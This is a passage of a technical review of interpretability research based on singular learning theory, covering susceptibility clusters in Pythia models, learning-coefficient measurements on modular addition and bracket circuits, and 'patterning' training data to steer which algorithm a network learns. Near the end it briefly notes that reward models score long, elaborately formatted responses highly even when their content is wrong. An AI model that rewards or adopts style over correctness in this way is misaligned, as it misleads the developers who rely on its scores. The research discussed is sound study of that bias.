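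*Towards Spectroscopy* uses these modes to rewrite the susceptibility of a token $y$ in context $x$:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

The coefficient $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ is the strength of context pattern $\alpha$ in $x$ times the strength of continuation pattern $\beta$ in $y$, and it depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. If two tokens share a strong mode and the network responds mainly to that mode, their susceptibilities should be similar.

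The second condition is essential because the formula is only a change of coordinates and holds for any network, including one that learned "in order to" and "in response to" as two unrelated phrases. In that network, some weight changes would harm one prediction but not the other, so it would respond to mode C and the two tokens could have quite different susceptibilities. A network that uses the same weights for both would respond only weakly to mode C. The susceptibilities may therefore show whether a network makes the groupings that the modes describe as possible.

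Chen and Murfet give a reason to expect weak modes to have little effect in practice. They prove that if removing those modes from the data barely changes the gradients, an SGLD chain follows nearly the same path. LLC estimates would then mostly reflect the stronger patterns. But how much the gradients change depends on the network, and the claim that they change little rests on a plausibility argument.

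### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Andrew Gordon, Garrett Baker and colleagues looked for such groups in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, for a total of 780,000, and estimated each token's susceptibilities for 32 components. Their clustering algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each component's column the same mean and variance, then subtract each token's average across the components. This removes the response that all components share.
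2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens.
3. Choose a token at random and simulate a random walk along the links that returns to the starting token with probability 0.001 at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
4. Starting from the top of the ranking, find the cutoff that gives the group with the lowest conductance, which is roughly the share of the group's link weight that leads outside it.
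5. If the group contains over 99% of the ranked tokens, treat it as part of the undivided main body and discard it. If it has fewer than 20 tokens, discard the starting token. Otherwise, save the group as a cluster.
6. Remove the saved or discarded tokens from the pool of possible starting points, and repeat until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

The algorithm found 510 clusters, with an average of 976 tokens each. At most 64% of the tokens therefore belong to a cluster. Some clusters separate different uses of one symbol, while others combine different tokens with a similar role:

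| Token or tokens | Use |
|---|---|
| `*` | multiplication in one group of clusters, text formatting in another |
| `(` | before a function's input in one cluster, before a multiple-choice letter in another |
| `00` | minutes in a time in one cluster, part of a hexadecimal number in another |
| h, u, y, o, w | variables after a multiplication sign |
| will, must, should, would | verbs after a subject |
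| thus, therefore, hence | logical connection after a conjunction |

The algorithm also separated opening quotation marks from closing ones. It found clusters for successive parts of an HTML tag, including the opening bracket, the tag's name and the closing bracket. A method that used only the identity of the next token would miss these distinctions.

Still, most clusters contain only a few different tokens. Their average entropy is 1.23, which corresponds to roughly two or three equally common tokens. Many capture fixed phrases, such as "United States" and "based on", or quirks of the data, such as file paths in Enron emails. There are also fewer distinct patterns than the 510 clusters, because some clusters overlap. Two contain "States" after "United", two contain "with" after "associated", and at least four contain "and" in lists or technical text.

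A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, named the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the names. They examined 30 random clusters and judged that, in most of them, one theme described more than 90% of the tokens. The algorithm formed the clusters without labels, but whether a cluster has a theme is still a subjective judgment.

Larger models gave fewer clusters:

| Model | Clusters | Curvature threshold $\gamma/a$ | Components measured |
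|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 100 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 100 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 100 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 100 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 30 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 30 | 410 |

A larger model presumably hasn't learned fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lower cluster count: sampling is harder in larger models, distances are noisier with more components, and responses to many patterns may overlap. The settings also differed, because $\gamma$ was 300 throughout but $a$ was raised from 3 to 10 for the two largest models, which lowered the curvature threshold. The cluster count is therefore a poor measure of how much structure a model contains.

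### What the match with sparse autoencoders shows

To check whether another method finds the same patterns, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They had no autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

They took up to 30 examples from each cluster, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature counted as active on the clustered token if its value was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in that passage. It matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature. One feature was active on 93.3% of the examples in a cluster of opening brackets after function names, but on 4.3% of examples from other clusters. Nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of examples from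 a random selection of other clusters.

The low rates on other clusters show that the features are fairly selective, but they don't show that each feature represents the same pattern as its cluster. The published list matches feature 1074 in layer 3 to three clusters that have little in common: variables named "v" after "Let", the LaTeX command "usepackage", and a file path in Enron emails. A feature can be active on several unrelated clusters and still have a low average across 20 others chosen at random.

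The 50.8% match rate also has no useful baseline. With about 98,000 features, many simple groups, such as all occurrences of "States" after "United", might have a match. Gordon and colleagues didn't report the match rate for groups based only on the next token and the one before it. If those groups matched just as often, the result would be weak evidence about susceptibilities. The rate could also be too low, because several features are usually active on a token, while the clustering algorithm assigns each token to at most one cluster.

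The features come from a different network, so even a perfect match would show that Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M both respond to a pattern, but not that they compute their responses in the same way.

### From a cluster to a mechanism

The best baseline in the study replaces the localized posterior with uniform noise ($a=0$). This changed the results, which suggests that the shape of the loss landscape matters. The algorithm found 288 clusters, with an average of 567 tokens and less variety among them. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The first principal component accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 71% for the usual susceptibilities, so the components' responses were harder to tell apart.

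This is good evidence that the loss term helps. But removing it also lets the weights move farther in steep directions, which does more damage to the network, so some of the difference could come from the amount of damage rather than its pattern. Reducing the noise until both methods raised the loss equally would make the comparison fairer. Uniform noise still produced more than half as many clusters, so some of the grouping doesn't depend on sampling the posterior.

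A more basic problem is that any good predictor of the same text might produce many of these clusters. To predict brackets well, a model has to recognise both function names and multiple-choice questions, whatever algorithm it uses. Gordon and colleagues found that tokens from the Pythia-14M clusters also tended to stay close together in the larger models, while random groups did not. So the clusters aren't peculiar to one network, but this also makes them less specific evidence about mechanisms, because models with 32 and 410 components are unlikely to have identical circuits.

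The clusters depend at least partly on training. In the small two-layer model, tokens showed little sorting by pattern early in training, and the untrained image classifier's loss kernel had no coherent structure. But there is no baseline built from the text alone. One could cluster the same 780,000 tokens using only each token's neighbors and the part of the Pile it came from, then see which susceptibility clusters remain unexplained. Clustering the network's activations, which take less compute to measure, would show whether using the weights adds any information.

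Two tokens can also have the same susceptibility for a component even though their losses depend on different weights within it. Suppose a head has two weights, $u$ and $v$, that vary independently around zero with the same distribution. One token's loss rises by $u^2$, another's by $v^2$, and the overall loss by $u^2+v^2$. Both tokens' losses have the same covariance with the overall loss, so their susceptibilities for this head are identical. The covariance between the tokens' losses is zero, so the loss kernel would distinguish them. It would therefore be useful to check whether the losses within each cluster are correlated, which could be done with the same samples.

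Ablation would test the mechanism more directly. If the network uses one circuit for variables after a multiplication sign, removing the parts that matter for "h" should also harm predictions of "u" and "y", but should harm predictions of the same letters in ordinary words less. Gordon and colleagues didn't run this test on their clusters. Without it, a cluster is a well-chosen set of examples for studying a possible mechanism that researchers still have to find.

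## Does the geometry agree with algorithms established by other means?

If nobody otherwise understands a network, it is hard to check whether a cluster of tokens or a fall in the LLC reflects its internal structure. Researchers can test this more strictly in networks whose algorithms they already know. Most of these networks are small, but Ji and colleagues have now run such a test on Pythia-1B.

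### Modular addition and grokking

The usual small test case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a prime $p$. A network trained on part of the addition table often memorises those examples first, gets other sums wrong for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The method the network learns that works for all sums uses waves of a few frequencies, and each frequency supports its own circuit for the whole task.

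In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the LLC of fully trained networks for primes $p$ up to 53. The estimates were close to $8p$. In theory, a network with a single circuit should have an LLC of $4p$, so the estimates were about twice the predicted value but grew linearly as predicted. When the same kind of network was trained on a random table, which it can only memorise, the estimate grew roughly with the square of the table's size. Up to size 25, it nearly equalled the number of training examples plus a constant. A table of size 25 has 500 training examples, whereas the $8p$ pattern would give 200.

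The LLC therefore distinguished memorising from calculating, but it did not on its own show how many circuits a network had learned. For $p=53$, different training runs produced between four and seven circuits, but their LLC estimates were all within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob argue that singular learning theory can explain this similarity.

They also didn't test whether the LLC separates two known variants of the method, called Clock and Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that seemingly different solutions to modular addition share one abstract algorithm, so it isn't clear that a good measurement should separate Clock from Pizza.

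*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks the LLC during grokking in two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. Averaged over 100 training runs with $p=53$, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to get new sums right. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall, and the LLC estimates used only the training examples, so the geometry revealed a change that training accuracy did not show. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, an ordinary measure of curvature, would have revealed it too, because it rose and fell in much the same way. The two measurements diverged only after grokking, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the sum of the eigenvalues began to rise.

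The paper also derives formulas for the LLC of these networks. Each neuron has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $c^2$ changes nothing, which leaves $3p-1$ constrained directions. For a typical solution with $K$ neurons, the LLC is then

$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(3p-1)$$

The measured final LLC did grow linearly with both $p$ and $K$, so two networks that add equally well can have very different LLCs if one is wider. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments, however, larger networks had only slightly higher LLCs.

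The formulas don't explain why the LLC falls during grokking. The memorisation formula gives at most $\tfrac12pK$, about a third of the value for the general solution, because it allows only the outgoing weights to vary. The evidence that the general solution has a lower LLC than the memorising one comes from the measurements.

### Sorting lists

One-layer transformers that sort lists of ten numbers give a similarly mixed result. In a model with two attention heads, the LLC began to fall around step 1,000, as the heads specialised in different ranges of numbers. This looks simpler than having both heads handle every number. However, the heads' attention patterns kept sharpening long after the LLC levelled off.

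The LLC also fell in a model with only one head, which could not divide work between heads, so a fall is not a reliable sign of specialisation. When researchers added noise to the training data, the two heads developed opposite effects on the output, but the LLC did not fall. In both tasks, the LLC often fell when a solution became more regular, but researchers had to inspect the weights to find out what had changed.

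### A bracket circuit found without geometry

For a stricter test in a real language model, Ji and colleagues chose bracket matching because they could identify its circuit without using geometry. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. A known algorithm solves the task by adding each opening bracket to the top of a list, called a stack, and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears.

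Pythia-1B has only partly learned to match brackets. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Finding the relevant information in a model's internal vectors does not establish that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on brackets and found that a simple linear readout could recover the depth of nesting. Removing the directions the readout used had no effect on accuracy in their harder tasks. Preventing the model from attending to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4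 when attention to a random position was blocked. In Pythia-1B, a linear readout could recover depth fairly well even before training.

Ji and colleagues therefore relied on interventions:

1. They zeroed the output of each of the 144 components in turn and measured the contrast, which is how much higher the model scores the right closing bracket than a wrong one.
2. They restored components to an ablated model one at a time, choosing the most helpful each time, until it had recovered 80% of the contrast.
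3. They used attention patterns, linear readouts and finer replacements to give 26 components a role in the stack algorithm.
4. They tested the roles on new strings by removing particular directions from the components' outputs.

| Role | Components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the token | MLP 0, all eight layer 0 heads | a table with one entry per token can replace the MLP |
| Update the stack | MLPs 1–5, heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 | removing the stack directions cuts accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8% |
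| Find the type of bracket to close | heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 | removing the answer directions from 14:1 costs 8.2 points |
| Convert it to a closing bracket | MLP 11 | removing its answer directions costs 8.4 points |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs 13–15 | removing the answer directions from any one adds 2.5–2.8 points |

Removing the same number of random directions instead of the stack directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, which is strong evidence for the second role. The account is incomplete, though, because the model retained 76% of its contrast when the researchers kept only the directions they had identified. People also supplied the stack algorithm, the prompts and the variables to look for.

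### One response map

Ji and colleagues argue that interventions and loss geometry should agree because both depend on the same function, the response map $G$. If a component's weights move by $u$, then $G(u)$ is the vector of changes in the log-odds of each possible next token at every scored position. A token's log-odds are the logarithm of its probability relative to that of a fixed reference token. When $G(u)$ is zero, the predictions are unchanged and so is the loss, which is the KL divergence from the original predictions. For small $u$, the loss lies between two fixed multiples of $\lVert G(u)\rVert^2$, so its LLC depends only on $G$.

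Intervening on a component and moving its weights both change the same predictions by changing the component's output. Copying the altered output into the original network exactly reproduces the predictions of the network with moved weights. Zeroing the output just changes it much more than a small movement of the weights would.

The Jacobian of $G$ is the matrix of its first derivatives. Its rank $\rho$ is the number of independent ways in which the predictions change as the component's weights move slightly. If this rank is constant in a small region around the trained weights, then

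$$\lambda=\frac{\rho}{2}$$

The proof uses new coordinates, the first $\rho$ of which each control one independent response, while the rest have no effect. The loss then behaves like $s_1^2+\dots+s_\rho^2$, and each square adds ½ to the LLC. In the earlier example with loss $(u+v)^2$, the only response is $u+v$, so the rank is 1 and the LLC is ½. The condition fails for the loss $w^4$ because the derivative of its response $w^2$ is zero at the minimum and nonzero on either side.

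This theorem explains what the LLC counts, but it doesn't imply that components with a high LLC matter more. The rank doesn't measure how strongly each constraint affects the predictions, but the effect of an ablation depends on that strength. Ji and colleagues therefore give a separate argument for the Fisher trace, the total curvature over all of a component's weights. If later layers come to rely more on a component's output, slightly changing its weights or removing its output should alter the predictions more.

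### Ranking components at the end of training

At the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of every component with a slower but more accurate sampler than SGLD. They compared these estimates with each component's ablation effect, measured as the KL divergence caused by zeroing its output. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures order the components identically, was 0.64 across all components, 0.51 among the attention heads and 0.80 among the MLPs.

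The agreement is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the LLC adds information beyond curvature, because the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically (correlation 0.997). The quadratic formula for the LLC estimate explains this similarity. With these settings, nearly all directions fell far below the curvature threshold of 0.1, so the estimate was close to a multiple of the trace. The eight heads in layer 0 had an average estimated LLC of only 0.52, although each has about 2.1 million weights.

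On natural text containing brackets, the correlation with ablation effects fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18. This test had only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 for the artificial strings, and nobody had identified the circuit on such text. The correlation was still only 0.19 when the researchers reduced each component's output by 1% instead of removing it, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the fall. An ablation moves the output in one direction, while the LLC estimate combines all the directions in which the weights can move, so the two needn't agree.

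Both correlations also depend on how the sampler scales its movements. In the main analysis, it moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of weights in the same matrix. When it instead moved every weight by a similar absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the overall size of the movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling. The exact LLC doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so this sensitivity is another effect of measuring at a finite scale.

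### Do they change together during training?

For the comparison over training, Ji and colleagues looked at changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They first removed whatever they could predict from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation across all 144 components. The last two columns show the same comparison with the ablation effects of other components.

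| Measurement | Meaning | Own ablation effect | Median effect in the model | Random other component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | total curvature over all the component's weights | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gain Fisher | curvature as the component's whole output grows or shrinks | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Large-temperature count | half the number of directions with curvature above about a millionth | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

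The correlation of 0.51 between Fisher trace and ablation effect is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because much of it comes from a trend that the whole model shares. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, but a component's Fisher trace followed the median effect in the model about as closely as it followed the component's own effect. The Fisher traces of most components fell and rose at similar times, whereas their ablation effects varied more. The Fisher trace does carry some information about individual components, since for 82% of them it matched the component's own effect better than it typically matched the others'.

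A component's Fisher trace can also change because other parts of the network change. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took a component's own weights, the earlier layers and the rest of the network from different checkpoints. In a sample of 33 components, the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the attributed change in the trace, earlier layers for 35% and the rest of the network for 44%. Late in training, the traces rose almost entirely because of changed inputs, while the components' own weights would typically have lowered them. A change in a single head's LLC curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the head itself has changed.

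The gain Fisher matches ablation far better, at 0.97. This is less surprising given that it measures curvature along a single direction, in which the component's output is multiplied by a number slightly above or below 1, and zeroing the output is a larger step in the same direction. Predicting the effect of the large step from a small one is useful, partly because it avoids having to choose what to replace the output with, but it isn't evidence that the many other directions in weight space reveal what a component does. Once the researchers controlled for the gain Fisher, the correlation for the Fisher trace dropped from 0.51 to 0.07.

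The large-temperature count comes closest to the LLC as the theory defines it. Its name refers to a large inverse temperature, which lowers the curvature threshold. The count correlated fairly well with ablation effects for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for the 26 components in it (0.09). The difference also appeared within heads and within MLPs, so it doesn't just reflect the mix of the two.

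Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components becoming stronger along directions that are already constrained. If the curvature along a direction rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the Fisher trace increases, but the count hardly changes because the direction was already well above the threshold. If this explanation is right, the exact LLC would also miss this kind of growth, because it depends on which directions the data constrain and not on how strongly. That would seriously limit the LLC's use for following a known circuit.

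The count also depends on the threshold. Each tenfold reduction in the threshold, down to a millionth, multiplied the count by about four, and further reductions raised it even faster. The spectrum has no gap separating constrained directions from free ones.

### Heads that can replace one another

Geometry might be more useful where single ablations fail because other heads compensate, as the eight heads in layer 0 do for much of training. At step 32,000, zeroing all eight together lowered the contrast by 2.80, but the effects of zeroing them one at a time summed to only 0.08, and their absolute values to only 0.46. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the single effects summed to 1.33, so the redundancy had largely disappeared.

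Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their single ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect. These figures exaggerate the difference because the first uses the KL divergence and the second uses the contrast score. With the contrast score for both, the correlation for single ablations was 0.22, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Still, there is no sign that the sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracks their joint effect.

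Measuring the LLC while moving all eight heads at once can reveal redundancy in principle, but at this scale it barely detected redundancy that was obvious from joint ablation. At the end of training, the group's joint LLC estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, as the quadratic formula predicts when heads constrain some of the same responses. At step 32,000, when the redundancy was much greater, the gap was only about 2% and within sampling error.

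Ji and colleagues had slightly more success with pairs of components. They measured how scaling one component's output changes the model's response to scaling another's, after removing what the Fisher matrix already explains. This quantity correlated weakly with the extra effect of ablating both components. The median correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 on three independent sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The researchers chose most of the pairs using the circuit they had already found.

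### How far does the sampler move the weights?

These measurements are all meant to describe the landscape near the trained weights, so Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the average KL divergence stays below 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1 and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. Inside this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. The next term in its expansion typically changed the LLC estimate by less than 0.1%, so sampling could detect very little beyond curvature.

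Every standard SGLD chain ended outside this region in tests on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints, with $\gamma=100$ and two common choices of $a$. After 160 steps, the typical displacement was 3.0 times the size of a typical weight with the smaller step size and 6.9 times with the larger. Most of the LLC estimates were negative.

Noise causes most of this movement. With the smaller step size, 160 steps of noise alone move each weight by about 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight. Keeping the chain inside the region would require a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, and the loss would then hardly influence the samples. So the researchers drew small random changes directly, checked that they stayed in the region, and computed the Fisher spectrum separately.

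Another of their experiments shows that the estimate can mislead when the sampler moves far from the trained weights. With much weaker localization, sampling all the weights of the final model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled models predicted closing brackets almost no better than chance. If the sampler reaches a similarly useless state from every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the model's original loss, so it rises whenever the model improves. The correlation between the estimate and the original loss was about −0.99 over the whole of training, though it was weaker after step 2,000.

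Over the course of training, these nonlocal estimates for single components still tracked how well a linear readout could recover the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after the usual controls, higher than for any local measurement. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the estimates would not show when the model learned to represent this distance.

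This matters most for LLC estimates in large models. Urdshals and colleagues used $\gamma=300$ for the Pythia models. A perfect sampler would then give each unconstrained weight a standard deviation of about 0.058, roughly four times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Their estimates may still measure how well a model withstands large disturbances, which would fit the link they found with rounding the weights. But Watanabe's theory describes a limit close to the minimum, so we can't assume it explains these estimates. Susceptibilities have a related problem. If the samples are far from the trained weights, the formula that turns a response into a covariance still holds, but the result describes heavily damaged versions of the network.

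The results for smaller models don't depend on these. Ji and colleagues didn't measure how far SGLD moves the two-layer transformer's weights, but the model's LLC curves and susceptibilities distinguished the induction heads in several training runs. That agreement holds even if the samples weren't local, though the theoretical explanation for it might not. It would help if researchers reported how much a model's predictions change along each SGLD chain, which takes little extra computation.

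The study also doesn't settle how well geometry matches circuits in general, because it covers only one model and one artificial task, which the model has only partly learned. The correlations might be higher for a skill that a model has mastered, or lower for one without such a clear algorithm. Testing this would require more circuits that researchers have established independently.

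## Can the measurements be used to change which algorithm is learned?

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring a trained network and checking whether the heads or tokens that respond alike also belong together by some other standard. A susceptibility predicts how a network's structure would shift if the data contained slightly more of some text, but researchers calculate it without training on the changed data. Retraining is a stricter test because it checks that prediction directly. If the prediction is right, giving the text more or less weight should strengthen or weaken the matching structure in a newly trained network. If susceptibilities mostly reflect sampling errors, the change should have no consistent effect on that structure.

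In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet turn this test into a method. They start from the change they want in the network and work backwards to the data that should produce it.

### Solving for the data

Let $\Delta q$ list the change in each training example's share of the data, and let $\Delta\mu$ list the resulting changes in the average observables. The response matrix $X$ has one row per observable and one column per example. The response to a mixture of examples is the sum of the responses to each, so for small changes

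$$\Delta\mu\approx a\,X\,\Delta q$$

where $a$ is the same multiplier of the loss as before. Patterning fixes $\Delta\mu$ and solves for $\Delta q$. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many solutions exist, and the pseudo-inverse $X^+$ picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

$$\Delta q=\frac1a\,X^+\Delta\mu,\qquad X^+=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$$

The second formula holds when no row of $X$ is a combination of the others.

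Suppose there are two heads and three equally common texts, A, B and C, with

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2&-1\\3&-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

and $a=1$ for simplicity. Both heads respond strongly and equally to text A, and they differ only slightly on B and C. The table gives the solution for two goals.

| Desired change (head 1, head 2) | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | +0.022 | −0.011 | −0.011 |
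| +0.1, −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

As a check on the second row, head 1 changes by $(-2)(-0.1)+(-1)(0.1)=0.1$ and head 2 by $(-1)(-0.1)+(-2)(0.1)=-0.1$. Each text starts with a share of one third, so this solution multiplies B's weight by 0.7 and C's by 1.3. A goal four times as large would require a negative share for B.

Moving the heads apart takes a data change 5.2 times as large as moving them together does. The singular value decomposition splits $X$ into a shared response of strength 5.2 and a contrast of strength 1, and the pseudo-inverse divides by these strengths, so the weaker response needs the larger change. Dividing by a small strength also magnifies errors. If sampling noise halved the measured contrast, the prescribed change would double. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) recommends replacing each factor $1/\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\kappa)$,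 where $\sigma$ is the strength and $\kappa$ is a small positive number. With $\kappa=1$, this halves the change prescribed for the contrast but reduces the change for the shared response by only 4%. The magnified errors matter in practice because real heads also share most of their response and differ only slightly.

The equation holds only for small changes, but an experiment needs a change large enough to see. Researchers have therefore used the equation's solution to set the direction of the change and chosen its size separately.

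### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the small two-layer model. *Structural Inference* had linked this circuit to the second principal component of the response matrix, so they reweighted tokens according to their position along that component.

They gave each token a score on the component. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence had strongly negative scores. They multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 for tokens scoring below −2, kept a weight of 1 for tokens scoring above 0, and used intermediate weights for tokens in between. They trained four models with each setting for about 20,000 steps.

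| Weight | Induction heads | Variance in second component (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | earlier and stronger than with weight 1 | 2.88% |
| 4 | earlier and stronger than with weight 1, often three | 2.16% |

The effect on the heads is clear and in the predicted direction. The share of variance fell when the circuit failed to form but did not rise when the circuit became stronger, so it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

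As a side effect, setting the weight to 0 changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On ordinary text, the models with a weight of 1 had the lowest loss and those with a weight of 0 had the highest, which makes sense because repetition is common and useful to predict.

### Would removing repeated sequences do the same?

Given what an induction circuit does, we would expect it not to form if training ignores repeated sequences. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights, using a hand-written rule to ignore the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. The rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. Only one of the model's 128 heads scored above 80% on a standard test of whether a head attends to the right earlier token, compared with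 12 in an ordinary model.

They also ran a control that Wang and Murfet did not, ignoring the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the control model 93.5%, and the model trained with the rule 13.3%. The drop therefore came from which tokens were ignored, and choosing them required no sampling. By contrast, measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model once.

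Wang and Murfet also left out the part of the solution that differs most from a rule that finds repeated sequences and changes their weight. The component contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, so the full solution would change the weights of both in opposite directions. They instead kept a weight of 1 for every token with a positive score, which made the intervention close to such a rule.

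Susceptibilities could still work better where a simple rule is too narrow. The rule used by Şahin and colleagues treats "National" with and without a leading space as different tokens, though a model can learn to copy from one to the other. A looser version that matched similar tokens suppressed copying further, but it removed 52.5% of the tokens and may have discarded other useful text. Susceptibilities might pick out the relevant tokens more precisely because they come from the network's own responses. Testing this would require training the same model separately with each method and comparing how much each weakens the circuit for the same amount of damage elsewhere.

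### Two rules that fit the same brackets

In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet try to control which of two algorithms a network learns. Small transformers judge whether strings of up to 40 round brackets are correctly nested. The training data omit strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The omitted strings are used to test which algorithm it has learned. Networks that check nesting reject these strings and have accuracy close to 1, while networks that count accept them and have accuracy close to 0.

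When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower LLC. To make nesting more likely, one should therefore look for data that lower its LLC or raise that of counting. Here the response matrix has just two rows, $\chi^N$ for a network that checks nesting and $\chi^C$ for one that counts. Each entry shows how adding more of one training string would change that network's LLC. If the rows have equal length, the pseudo-inverse gives

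$$\Delta q\propto\chi^C-\chi^N$$

as it does for the second goal in the worked example, where the solution is proportional to the difference between the rows. Wang and Murfet also assume that the rows are perpendicular, but equal length is enough.

They measured the responses of 30 existing networks to 1,024 strings, then compared the three networks with the highest test accuracy with the three with the lowest. Instead of using the differences as weights, they read the strings with the largest differences and wrote programs to generate more like them:

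- An "almost nested" string is correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding such strings should raise the LLC of nesting.
- An "almost equal" string has two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are in the lead for at least as much of the string as opening ones. Adding such strings should raise the LLC of counting.

This step involved some judgement. The strings with the largest differences at the second extreme were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so the researchers instead described the incorrect strings there, whose differences were nearly as large.

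They replaced many of the incorrect training strings with the new ones and trained 100 networks on each dataset. They also measured the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on the new data.

| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | – | 0.310 |
| with "almost nested" strings | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| with "almost equal" strings | fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

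The "almost nested" strings worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned to count, even though both rules give the same answer on every string in the new data. The "almost equal" strings had a smaller effect, perhaps because they were less rare to begin with. Random sampling produces about seven times as many of them as "almost nested" strings.

However, the "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of counting but instead lowered both LLCs. Nesting's LLC fell further and nesting became more common, as theory predicts, but the susceptibilities had not correctly predicted how the LLCs would change. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation. The result supports the link between LLCs and the choice of algorithm better than it supports the link between susceptibilities and LLCs. Even the evidence for the first link comes from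 only two modified datasets, and a random guess would get the direction of both shifts right a quarter of the time.

The "almost equal" strings may also have a simpler explanation. Their counts of opening and closing brackets differ by only two, so they are hard to reject by counting roughly. But closing brackets often outnumber opening ones partway through, which makes the strings easy to reject by checking the nesting. A person comparing the two rules might have thought of adding such strings without measuring anything. The much larger effect of the "almost nested" strings is harder to foresee, because they narrowly fail both tests. It would be useful to test whether other strings with counts that differ by two, chosen without susceptibilities, have a similar effect.

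### Making a reward model less sensitive to style

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model. Reward models score possible responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. They learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The response marked as better is often longer, so reward models tend to give higher scores to long responses and elaborate formatting even when the content is wrong.

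The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion weights, on 74,508 pairs. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles, from short to long and formatted. Style helps the model identify the correct response when that response is the more elaborate one, but misleads it when the incorrect response is more elaborate.

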